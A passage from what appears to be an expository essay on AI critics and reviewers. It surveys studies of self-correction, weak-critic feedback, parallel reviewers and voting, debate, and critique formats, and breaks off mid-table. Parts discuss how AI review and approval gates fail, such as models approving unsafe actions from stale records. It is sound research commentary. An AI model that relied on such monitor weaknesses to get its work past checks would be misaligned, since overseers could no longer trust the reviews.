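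Repeated feedback corrected few of these errors. After five turns of answering and checking, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. These rates won't apply to the models used for code review, which are far larger, and medical images are hard for the small models tested here. But the results show how the self-correction problem of 2023 can persist when a model rechecks its answer without new information.

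The researchers got better results by asking a narrower question. They had the model produce a rival answer and name a visible difference between the two, such as which side of the body a shadow is on. A fresh session then described that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule decided which answer the description supported. In a trial, this method withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and from 12.1% of the right ones. So a self-critic can do better if it has to make a specific observation, though the method still rejects some right answers.

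### How a weaker critic can help

A critic does not have to be as capable as the author, because it only has to point out a possible mistake that the author can then check and fix. For example, a small model that could not write the sales-export function might still flag that the loop could miss the last day of the month.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker model's critiques can improve a stronger model's answers, using pairs of open models. On 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the stronger model answered 71.7% correctly and the weaker one 40.0%. After revising its answers using the weaker model's critiques, the stronger model got 75.0%, a gain of two problems. With another pair of models, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA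 Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers did not test having the author critique itself or revise without a critique, so some of the gain may come from trying again. To see how much the critique's quality mattered, they reused a single critique across sixteen attempts at each task. Where possible, they picked either a good critique, which had turned a wrong answer right, or a bad one, which had turned a right answer wrong. On the science questions, at least one of the sixteen attempts succeeded 92.4% of the time with the good critique, 83.3% with the bad one, and 83.8% with no critique or revision. On IFEval, however, even the bad critiques gave 88.0%, against 77.8% with no revision, so much of the improvement on that test may have come from trying again.

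In Song's experiment, the lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the fewest planted errors, but its comments had the highest precision of any reviewer's. It is a poor choice for finding every fault, but its few comments might still help an author revise. Song did not have the author revise anything, so the experiment can't show whether they would.

Jin, Li and colleagues also trained the author to do without the weak critic. Their method, *on-policy critique distillation*, works like the training of Cursor's Composer model on inserted hints. In each round:

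1. The author writes several answers to each task.
2. The weak critic comments on each answer, and the author revises it.
3. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
4. Training moves the author, which sees only the task, towards the token probabilities of a frozen copy that has also read the critique.

For an original answer $y$, a task $x$ and a critique $c$, the training loss is

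$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\|\; p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the author's probabilities are from the frozen copy's. The trained author writes new answers in the next round, so the critic comments on the author's current mistakes.

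Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions that the researchers held out of training, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end, so the gain on reasoning was small and unstable. The filter also limits the method to tasks where the revised answer can be checked, such as those with an answer key or a test. The weak critic can guide the author on these tasks, but the experiment does not show that it could supervise the author on tasks that nobody can check.

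### Parallel reviewers and votes

Using several critics requires deciding what each one sees and how to combine their comments. In a common design, reviewers work in parallel, and other models then vote on each finding. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes this design at Anthropic, on the team that develops the coding agent Claude Code. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of that team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026).

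Before the author opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the changes in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. Anthropic's documentation for its Code Review product describes a similar process, in which each agent looks for a different class of problem and a later step checks the reported problems against how the code behaves.

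The Claude Code team runs a separate review for security problems, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. Another model estimates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. New features go to Anthropic's employees before other users, and the team can quickly switch them off or undo them.

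From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more pull requests in total. The company is also reporting on its own product, without a comparison group. Several layers of checking work together, so we can't tell from these figures how much the voting contributed.

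A programmer who writes as paddo objected that every reviewer in this process is Claude. Paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) argues that votes by copies of one model are not independent, because five copies share the same blind spot. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four runs of one coding task, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

Paddo's logs contained 51 cases in which a model from another developer had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One serious bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

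These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The most useful comparison would be how often a second Claude review found a serious bug, but the logs don't include it. Song's results suggest that a second Claude review would have found some, though perhaps fewer. Paddo's objection is a sound criticism of the votes, but we can't tell from the logs how much a different model would improve Anthropic's process, which also includes tests and human approval.

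Voting can also discard correct findings without anyone noticing. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a review system can raise its precision by discarding more comments, and that its report won't show how many of those comments were right. When Kwon once required models from different developers to agree on each finding, there were fewer errors, but the number of findings also fell from eight to six. That is a single observation, but the risk is general, because a majority vote is likely to reject a finding that only one reviewer made. Catching faults that other reviewers miss may be the main reason for having several reviewers. A developer can limit the damage by logging the rejected findings and having someone check a sample.

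### Different evidence matters more than a different model

Two models can also agree on something false because they have read the same false information. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from shared weaknesses. In one of its simulated tasks, an agent proposes to change a database's structure, which requires a current approval. Someone has revoked the approval, but an out-of-date copy of the records still shows it. Two models that read this copy will both let the change through.

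The researchers had two small models vote on proposed actions, and an action went ahead only if both votes were in favor. They varied whether the votes came from one model or two, and whether the votes relied on one source of records or two.

| Votes | Same source | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed. The main model approved about 75% in a single vote, and a repeat vote by that model on the same records made almost no difference. A second model reduced the rate by 11 percentage points, while a second source reduced it by 41. The 11-point drop is partly due to the second model's strictness, since it also rejected far more of the safe proposals.

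An independent source helps only if it is right and the reviewer can use it. When every source was out of date, two models with two sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. On questions about financial tables, the advantage disappeared. One model rejected every answer, and the other approved 17% of wrong answers when it saw a corrupted table and 20% when it saw the correct one. The main test used artificial faults and models with about 4 billion parameters, so the ratio between the two effects may be quite different for larger models.

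Code reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer. If the March test wrongly expected 30 rows, any number of reviewers who trusted it would approve the faulty loop, but checking a calendar would show that March has 31 days. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that voting counts endorsements but does not test whether a claim is true. I would therefore give a second reviewer new evidence, such as the user's original report or the output of the running program, before adding a third or fourth vote on the same patch.

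### Debate, blind review and chains

In a *debate*, models see one another's work, criticise it and revise their own. This can expose weak arguments, but it can also make their work more alike. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a form of blind peer review on 100 prompts for short science-fiction stories. In the peer review, three AI writers with different assigned personalities each wrote a draft and commented on the other two. They then used the comments to revise their own drafts, without seeing the others' revisions.

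GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on each of five qualities. When Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote the stories, the average score was 3.54 for a single draft, 3.74 for debate and 4.00 for blind review. A discussion format in which the authors read one another's drafts but did not write critiques scored 3.84. Blind review also produced stories that differed slightly more from a collection of classic science fiction.

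Li and colleagues credit the restriction on what the AI authors could see, but the formats differed in other ways. The debaters had no assigned personalities, and the authors in the discussion received no targeted criticism. The experiment didn't include a version of blind review in which the authors could see one another's revisions, so it can't isolate the effect of hiding them. It also relied on a judge's opinion of very short stories, and its lessons may not extend to work with a right answer.

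Debate can go wrong even if everyone reasons sensibly and tells the truth. Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to accept a patch. Each knows two reasons to accept it and one to reject it, and they have no reasons in common, so all three would accept. Each then mentions only its objection, as a conscientious critic might. Every reviewer now knows two reasons to accept and three to reject, so all three change their minds, although together they know six reasons to accept and only three to reject. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) presents a formal model of deliberation with a similar example, in which one round of discussion moves a group from the better option to unanimous support for the worse one. The reviewers in the patch example could avoid this by sharing all their evidence, including their reasons to accept.

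Sharing conclusions is riskier than sharing evidence. *POIROT* (2026) tested groups of agents on identifying which member of their team had caused a failure. The agents voted either alone or after reading each member's assessment of its own work. Reading the assessments made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and task. Votes were unanimous in 0–39% of cases without the assessments, depending on the combination, and in 30–79% with them. But on a simulated trading task, reading the assessments lowered the group's accuracy by 49 percentage points for two models and by about 13 for a third.

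This happened partly because the agents began answering a different question. An agent working alone usually named the most serious fault it had seen. After reading the reports, it listed anything unusual and accused innocent agents along with the one at fault. So agreement rose, but the votes became less informative.

The same danger exists when reviewers work in a chain and each reads the previous reviewer's verdict. In an early pilot by Song, a checking model and a supervising model that could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes letting reviewers of a shared knowledge base discuss an entry but hiding their votes from one another until voting closes.

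The evidence for hiding a list of findings is weaker than the evidence for hiding a verdict. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each type of review three times. Two-pass reviews found the defect in 22 of 24 runs when the second pass could not see another model's list, and in 18 of 24 when it could. But the first group was already ahead by 20 to 15 after the first pass, when the prompts were identical and the list had not yet been shown to either group.

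I think it is safest for reviewers to work alone first and then compare evidence. A later reviewer can still use an earlier critique, for example to check whether a reported bug is real, but that reviewer's agreement should not count as a second independent discovery.

### How many rounds to run

An extra round can find new errors, but the returns fall quickly. In Song's experiment, the second pass in the same conversation had the lowest F1 of the ten conditions. Some decline is natural, because that score covers only the second list and the prompt told Claude to concentrate on what it had missed the first time. In one run, the two passes together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors (35%), compared with an average of 28% for a first pass. About four-fifths of the second pass's comments matched no planted error, though.

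Kwon's small study suggests the same thing. Second passes added two or three detections to each set of 24 runs without losing any earlier ones. All the additions came from one of the eight pieces of code, and none of the differences was statistically significant after Kwon allowed for the repeated runs.

A critic may never run out of complaints, because it can keep raising false alarms after the real faults are fixed. Suppose a draft has ten faults, and in each round the critic finds 40% of those remaining and raises four false alarms. If the author fixes only the real faults, the critic finds four of them in the first round, about 1.4 in the third and about 0.5 in the fifth, still with four false alarms each time. This calculation is optimistic, since a critic that has missed a fault once is likely to miss it again, and some fixes introduce new faults.

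One pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, paddo reports. That is sensible, because a long series of bugs in one patch may mean the whole approach is wrong. Paddo's own system had no limit, and its reviewers kept finding refund bugs in one large pull request. Many were real, but paddo suspects that earlier fixes had caused some of them.

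I know of no experiments that support a limit of three rounds, and the right limit will depend on the task. If there is a reliable test, the loop can stop once the test passes and no serious finding remains open. Without one, two or three rounds are a reasonable limit, and changing the reviewer or the evidence is likely to help more than another round with the same critic.

Reaching the limit on rounds does not mean the work is good. A lecture on cross-model review at UT Austin recommends that the author answer every finding by fixing it, refuting it with evidence or referring it to a person. If the same serious objection is still open after the last round, the author and critic should state exactly what they disagree about, and a person should decide.

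## What should a critique say: comments, questions or rewrites?

A critic has to describe a fault in a form the author can use. The best form depends on how sure the critic is and how much the author can check or work out alone.

Suppose an AI author summarises a drug trial and writes that the drug "halves deaths". The trial's report supports this only for patients over 75, of whom 4 in 1,000 died with the drug and 8 in 1,000 without it. A critic could report the fault in five ways.

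| Form | What the critic writes | What the author can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 out of 5 | The draft has a problem somewhere |
| General remark | "Be more careful with statistics." | The rough kind of fault, but not its place |
| Annotation | On "halves deaths": "The source reports this only for patients over 75 (4 against 8 deaths per 1,000). Name the group and give both rates." | The place, the reason and a fix, all of which the author can check |
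| Question | On "halves deaths": "Which patients does this figure describe?" | The place and what to look up, but not the answer |
| Rewrite | "Among patients over 75, 4 in 1,000 died with the drug and 8 in 1,000 without it." | The exact fix, but not the reason for it |

An author that acts on the general remark may add cautious wording to every number, including the sound ones. The rewrite fixes the sentence immediately, but an author that pastes it in may repeat the mistake in the next summary, because the new sentence doesn't explain what was wrong.

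General advice has the advantage of applying to other drafts, so a critic can add a rule to its annotation, such as "Name the group that each figure describes." That rule would make sense in the author's stored instructions, but a correction about patients over 75 would not.

### The parts of an annotation

A full annotation on "halves deaths" would have seven parts:

- Place: the words "halves deaths" in the summary's second sentence.
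- Claim: the draft applies a result for one group to all patients.
- Evidence: the line of the results table for patients over 75, with 4 and 8 deaths per 1,000.
- Why it matters: younger patients may expect a benefit that the trial did not show for them.
- Severity: high, so the author should fix it before anyone relies on the summary.
- Proposed change: name the group and give both rates.
- Confidence: high that these figures describe only patients over 75, but low on whether the drug also helped younger ones.

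A comment about a typo needs only the location and the correction. When the author might dispute a comment, it helps to keep its parts separate, because a critic can be right about one and wrong about another. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study often agreed with an AI reviewer's facts but not with its judgment of how serious the problem was, as with the request for data that CERN keeps internal. If severity is on its own line, an author can accept the claim and still decline the change.

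Kim and colleagues asked the AI reviewers in that study to give each criticism a short title and a claim. The claim had to state the main point, the part of the paper at issue and the criterion it came under, such as validity or the use of statistics. The reviewers had to support it with exact quotations from the paper, its code or other literature, and to explain the problem in a comment of five to seven sentences after each quotation. The prompt also told them to sort their criticisms by importance and not to speculate when unsure.

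One of these criticisms concerned a method for simulating how molecules move. The AI reviewer claimed that a central calculation could break down when the method's stored examples became too similar. It quoted the paper's description of the calculation, the code that ran it without a safeguard, and a warning in the documentation of SciPy, the software library the code used. It also reported triggering the failure in a minimal test. Readers could check each piece of this evidence.

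Quotations are much weaker evidence that something is missing, because no single sentence can show what the rest of a paper leaves out. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly claimed that the air-pollution study ignored a known bias, it quoted a real sentence about how the study calculated future pollution. A critic that thinks something is missing should list where it looked, for example "I searched the methods and the supplement for 'bias' and 'calibration'." If it hasn't looked everywhere, it should ask a question instead.

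The format had no line for confidence or a proposed change, and only the order of the criticisms indicated their severity. Kim and colleagues later built a public reviewing tool that pairs each criticism with a suggested edit to the manuscript or, where the code is available, a patch the author can run. A runnable patch is especially useful because the author can test it without trusting the critic.

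### A trial of more specific comments

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large randomised trial that tested whether AI feedback can get people to supply the missing parts of their own comments. The trial took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI system critiqued the reviews people had written of papers, and the reviewers, like authors, could then revise their work.

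The system's prompt defined a specific, actionable comment as one that identifies the relevant section, paragraph, figure or table, states the issue explicitly and explains why it is a problem. The comment should also give at least one example of the problem and one of what would resolve it. These requirements cover most of the seven parts, but not severity or confidence.

The system ran Claude Sonnet 3.5 in five roles. Two copies of the model read the paper and the review and drafted feedback separately. A third merged their lists, a fourth corrected mistakes and removed nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Four automatic checks then tested whether the feedback:

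1. made a suggestion instead of only praising the reviewer;
2. addressed the reviewer and not the paper's authors;
3. added something to what the reviewer had already written;
4. had the right format.

If the feedback failed a check, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. Over 96% of the feedback passed. None of the four checks tested whether the feedback was true, so accuracy depended on the earlier stages, especially the fourth model, which was instructed to verify every quotation and factual claim.

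Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It classified 2,692 as needing none, and its feedback on the other 829 failed the checks. Reviewers received three or four suggestions on average, about an hour after submitting the review, and were free to ignore them.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the first leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't get any. But even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would still be 22.4%, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

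Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, or about 18% of those sent. Two researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. In all 100 cases, the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result is good evidence that adopted suggestions usually helped, but it doesn't measure how much the feedback improved the average review.

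The feedback also affected the later discussion. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* reports that authors wrote rebuttals that were 48 words longer, on average, when the reviewer had been in the feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clearer reviews gave authors more to respond to, though longer rebuttals aren't necessarily better.

Two of their examples show how differently people can use a suggestion. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper and asked what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which a single experiment could answer. Another reviewer complained that a paper on image classification neglected other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions as examples, and the reviewer pasted both into the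 review word for word. Both reviews became more specific, but only the first change clearly shows that the reviewer thought about the feedback.

The system could tell a reviewer that the paper already contained something only if it was certain and could quote the passage. This strict standard of evidence reduced the risk of false corrections, but it also meant that the system rarely made such comments.

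The trial can't show whether questions or instructions worked better, because it compared no feedback with feedback that mixed the two. The participants were also human, and they ignored most of the feedback they received. An AI author may adopt a much larger share of a critic's suggestions, including bad ones.

### Four kinds of question

A *clarifying* question is about something the author knows and the critic doesn't. In the drug example, the critic might ask, "Is this summary only for doctors who treat patients over 75?" If it is, a clear heading may be enough to fix the problem. Similarly, a human reviewer of the molecular-simulation paper asked whether its authors would advise using certain other quantum-chemistry methods.

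A source can settle a *verifying* question, such as "How many patients over 75 were in the trial?" If 1,000 took the drug and 1,000 did not, the result would rest on only 12 deaths, split 4 to 8. A drug with no effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so even the rewrite in the table would need a warning that the difference could be due to chance.

A *probing* question asks for a missing reason, for example "Why does the summary lead with patients over 75?" The author may have a good reason, or may realize while trying to answer that it has none.

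A *counterexample* question describes a case in which the claim would fail: "If the drug did nothing for younger patients, would it still be true that it halves deaths?" The case has to fit the claim. In the ICLR prompt, a reviewer disputes the assumption that most models of a certain type do better on one kind of data by naming a dataset that doesn't follow the pattern. The recommended feedback is to ask the paper's authors for evidence instead of just disagreeing. This is sensible because a single exception can't refute a claim about most models, though it could refute a claim about all of them.

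In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model draft an answer and write questions to check its facts. The model answered the questions without seeing the draft, because it might otherwise repeat what the draft said. It then used the answers to revise the draft. The method that Jin, Zhao and colleagues used on medical images follows the same principle.

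For the same reason, a verifying question shouldn't contain the answer under test. If a draft claims that a drug halved deaths, the critic can ask "What were the death rates with and without the drug?" so that the author goes back to the source. The author may just agree with the draft if the question is "Did the drug halve deaths?"

### When to ask and when to tell

A question makes most sense when the critic is unsure. In one example from the ICLR prompt, a reviewer calls a method insufficiently innovative and then admits to not being an expert, and the recommended fix is to turn the objection into a question about how the method differs from earlier ones. The prompt also tells the system to leave clear questions alone even if they propose no change, because a question may just express a reviewer's confusion.

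A question is also better when a problem has several possible fixes and the choice depends on the author's purpose. In the drug summary, the author could name the group, replace the figure with one for all patients, or remove the sentence. A critic that has only the text may choose the wrong fix.

The strongest reason for a critic to ask a question is that its correction might be wrong. For example, a hasty critic might write, "The drug does not halve deaths. Remove this claim." An author that complied would delete a result that the source reports for older patients.

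A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the author's ability. Suppose a share $p$ of the critic's claims are right and the author carries out every instruction. Each right change gains $b$, and each wrong one costs $h$. If the critic asks instead, the author investigates and reaches the right conclusion with probability $q$, whether or not the critic's suspicion was correct. Asking then gives the better average result when

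$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b}{h}$$

If a wrong change does as much harm as a right one does good, asking is better whenever the author is more reliable on the point than the critic. If a wrong change does three times as much harm and the critic is right 90% of the time, asking is better whenever the author is right more than 75% of the time.

The calculation leaves out the effort of investigating, which is a drawback of asking questions. It also assumes that the author follows instructions without checking them. An author that checks each instruction before acting gets much of the benefit of a question, so the freedom to disagree may matter more than how the critic phrases its comment.

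A critic that finds a plain error should state it. If the March export has 30 rows instead of 31 and the critic can see that the loop stops a day early, asking "Does this loop include the end date?" only adds a step. It may also leave the author unsure whether the critic wants an answer or a change. Stating the fix is also better when the author is too weak to infer it from a question. For example, an author that misread a results table may misread it again when asked which patients a figure describes.

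Questions can also be wrong. *ReviewScore*, a 2025 dataset by Kim and colleagues, contains 657 points from reviews of machine-learning papers, 143 of which are questions. Each question is labelled by whether the paper already answers it, since a reviewer who asks for something already there has misread the paper. Such a question does less damage than a false instruction, but answering it still takes the author's time.

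Clarifying questions are most useful when a person holds the missing information. In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) tested a writing system that asks its human co-author which ideas appeal, what order they should come in and whether a passage is acceptable. Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with it and one with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model. They felt COWRITER helped them express their own views better, and they felt more ownership of the result. Unlike the ordinary assistant, COWRITER also had a separate reviewer and a progress log, so the questions may explain only part of the difference. But a critic could learn about the students' personal experiences only by asking them.

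### What the author can reply

An author needs at least four possible replies to a critique. In the drug example, they might look like this:

- Accept: "I have named the group and given both rates."
- Reject with a reason: "The heading already limits this section to patients over 75."
- Answer: "There were 1,000 patients over 75 in each half of the trial."
- Ask back: "Should the summary cover younger patients, or leave them out?"

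If the author can't reject a comment and give a written reason, it has to either make a change it believes is wrong or ignore the comment. If it ignores the comment, a later reviewer can't tell whether the author disagreed or missed it, and may raise the point again. A written reason also gives the critic something to check. The author should support a rejection with evidence, just as the critic should support a claim. Otherwise, a stubborn author could dismiss every comment.

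Asking critics to clarify is useful when a comment is too vague to act on or when two comments conflict. If one critic wants the summary to be shorter and another wants more figures, the author can't fully satisfy both and needs to know which matters more.

Some systems already allow such replies. Kim and colleagues' public reviewing tool has a debate mode in which the author can challenge a criticism, and the AI reviewer defends the criticism or concedes the point. In Savytski, Lei and colleagues' *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026), simulated viewers critique AI-generated videos, and the human creator can accept, reject or reinterpret their suggestions. Amar and colleagues use a monitoring program to remind COWRITER's main agent of unresolved questions and requests. The ICLR system, by contrast, gave feedback once and took no replies, so a reviewer who thought a suggestion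 was wrong could only ignore it.

### General advice or an exact location?

A comment on an exact passage helps only if the author can see that passage. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an author and a critic together on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. In their method, ECHO, the critic reads the author's first attempt and its official score. The critic may then give one or two brief, high-level suggestions, without praise or references to specific text.

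These restrictions make sense because ECHO's author starts the task again instead of revising its first attempt, and it is given only the original instructions and the critique. A comment on the third step of the old attempt would be of little use to an author that can't see that attempt, but advice such as "Check the size and the price before buying" would still apply.

Even under these rules, the critiques became more precise as training went on. Li and colleagues used another model to sort them by level of detail. On the shopping tasks, the share offering only coarse guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share identifying precise errors or decision points rose from 13% to 42%. On simulated science experiments, the precise share similarly rose from 10% to 47%. Early on, the author often struggled with the basics of using the environment, so it needed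 broad procedural advice, but later it made subtler planning mistakes.

Training rewarded the critic for raising the author's score, so the shift suggests that critics should become more specific as the author improves. But Li and colleagues did not compare the effects of coarse and precise critiques on the same author. The late critiques may have been more precise only because the remaining faults were smaller.

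Difficult tasks can also call for more detailed feedback. Li and colleagues describe an earlier training method, Scaf-GRPO, whose hints go from abstract to concrete depending on how well the model is doing. A critic could do the same within a single review by asking which patients the figure describes, then pointing to the results table if the author can't answer, and giving the corrected sentence only if that fails. This would take more rounds, so it makes most sense when the author is meant to learn from the exchange. If only the current draft matters, the critic might as well give the full annotation at once.

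### Suggestions and rewrites

A critic can suggest a change without making it. In Du, Zuo and colleagues' *CriticGen* (2026), the critic first lists criteria specific to the answer under review, each with a scale from 0 to 5. For each criterion, it then gives a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer, in that order.

The reason identifies what is wrong with the draft, and the suggestion describes how to fix it. For the drug summary, the reason might be that the draft applies a subgroup result to everyone. The suggestion would be to replace "halves deaths" with the two death rates and name the group. Du and colleagues call such a suggestion "executable" because it specifies the kind of edit and its content.

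The researchers trained the critic on about 1.2 million examples, mostly of mathematical and other reasoning problems. GPT-5 wrote the examples, and they kept only those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score. In a separate test on 240 answers, human raters judged the tailored criteria more relevant than a fixed checklist of similar length (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5). The advantage in coverage was smaller (4.24 against 4.03).

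CriticGen's rewrites improved 73.2% of the answers, left about 20% at the same score and made 6.7% worse. But GPT-5 judged the rewrites, and it had also written the examples that taught the critic to rewrite. GPT-5 judged each rewrite only on the criterion it was meant to address, so a rewrite could count as an improvement while making the answer worse in another respect. An answer with eight criteria also gets eight new versions, one for each, and someone still has to combine them.

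Critiques may sometimes be more useful than finished solutions for training an AI author. Li and colleagues compared ECHO with LUFFY, a method that supplies correct solutions from a stronger model. The model trained with ECHO's critiques averaged 77.9 points over four kinds of task, against 65.2 with LUFFY. But ordinary reinforcement learning, with neither critiques nor solutions, averaged 70.6, so LUFFY may have suited these tasks poorly for reasons unrelated to the difference between critiques and solutions.

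Rewrites work best when the change is small and the author can check it, such as a corrected date or a patch that comes with a test. A rewrite of a whole document is harder to check. It may fix the reported fault but also change sentences nobody had complained about, so the author should compare the two versions before accepting it.

### Published formats compared

Published critics differ widely in how much they may write and what they must include.

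| Critic | Limit | Contents | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five criticisms | Title, claim, criterion, quotations with comments | No |
| Thakkar and colleagues | One or two sentences per comment | The reviewer's comment and feedback on it | No |
| Li and colleagues | One or two suggestions | General advice on how to act | No |
| Du and colleagues | One set per criterion | Score, reason, suggestion, rewritten answer | Reasons may mention strengths |
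| Savytski and colleagues | Main issues in each category, with minor ones apart | Description, category, urgency | No |
| Amar and colleagues | A concise review | Strengths, issues, suggested fixes | Yes |

The video system's format is useful when there are many critics. In one test, 50 simulated viewers commented on each video. Savytski and colleagues found that summarising all the comments directly gave a coarse result that missed important issues. Their system instead breaks the comments into separate records, groups them by category and ranks them by urgency. For each category, the creator sees a one-sentence summary, three typical complaints and the number of comments supporting the summary. These counts help with matters of taste, where the number of dissatisfied viewers is informative, but, like votes, they are less useful for factual errors.

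Leaving out praise saves space and keeps attention on what needs to change. But a short list of strengths can show the author what to leave alone, which matters most when the author rewrites the whole text each round.

A longer list of criticisms doesn't necessarily cover much more. Kim and colleagues tested two reviewing systems on their benchmark, both using Claude Opus 4.7. Their own system, limited to five criticisms, made 4.7 per paper, with a precision of 71.5% and a recall of 39.0%. OpenAIReview, which had no limit, made 18.6 per paper, but its recall was only 41.0% and its precision was lower, at 57.6%. However, the systems also differed in other ways, and GPT-5.4's recall had risen considerably when its limit was raised from five to fifteen. A sensible compromise is to let the critic report every serious fault but require it to rank them.

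A critic should also be free to report no problems. ECHO's critic returns "none" when an attempt gets full marks, and the ICLR system sent no suggestions on reviews that it judged good enough. The AI reviewers in the *Nature*-family study were allowed to make no criticisms, but they always made at least two.

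## Do a critic's comments cause the improvement, and how are critics trained?

A revision can be better than the first draft for reasons unrelated to the critique. Suppose a critic tells the author of a drug-trial summary to shorten the introduction. While rewriting, the author notices that the drug "halves deaths" only among patients over 75, and corrects the claim. The summary is now much better, although the critic missed its most serious error.

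In a loop like the one in Madaan and colleagues' *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes, critiques and revises its own work without additional training. Comparing the last version with the first measures the effect of the whole loop, including the extra attempts. To isolate the effect of the critique, an experiment has to keep the task, the draft and the model revising it the same and change only the feedback. It also has to keep every revision, because discarding the failures would make any critic look useful.

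### Four kinds of feedback on the same drafts

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote first drafts that averaged 72.33 points. It then revised the same drafts under each of four conditions.

| Feedback the author received | What it tests | Gain in points |
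|---|---|---|
| None | A second attempt | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | A request to improve | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | Detailed but irrelevant comments | 0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | Relevant comments | 2.78 |

A second attempt alone accounts for about a third of the gain, and the content of the critique accounts for the other two thirds. A critique of the wrong draft was worse than none, presumably because the author tried to follow advice that didn't apply.

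The 2.78-point gain came with a specially trained critic. With gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open model without that training, the gain was 1.49 points. A second attempt alone accounts for 0.97 of those points, so this critic's comments added only 0.52.

On agent tasks, a similar control gave a clearer result. In the ECHO experiments, Li and colleagues had the author restart each task with and without critiques, averaging eight new attempts in each case. Late in training, new attempts with critiques scored 7.54 points higher than the original on the shopping tasks, while those without critiques scored 0.23 points higher. On the science tasks, the gains were 3.78 and 0.34 points. However, the critic had seen the original attempt's official score, and the author would have less help without that information.

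In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, WebLoop, to write web pages, critique them and revise them. They trained a second copy to write and revise without critiques. On WebGen-Bench, which tests whether models can build working websites, WebLoop's revised pages reached 38.9% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for the other model's. The researchers conclude that a second attempt can't explain this gap, since both models had one.

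But most of the gap was there before any revision. WebLoop's first drafts scored 34.2% and the other model's scored 22.6%. Revising then added 4.7 points with a critique and 4.1 without. On a second test, WebRise, revising added 2.4 points with a critique and 4.4 without. This comparison is a little unfair to WebLoop, because better drafts leave less room for improvement. Even so, the critiques seem to have helped mainly during training, by making the model's first drafts better.

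### Larger critics and larger authors

A developer with money for one large model has to decide whether it should be the critic or the author. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues tested both choices on 1,000 WritingBench tasks. First they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion, keeping the author and draft the same. Then they gave the same draft and critique to a larger author. Judges scored the critique's quality and how closely the revision followed it, both on a 10-point scale.

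| Change | Quality of critique | How closely the author followed it | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
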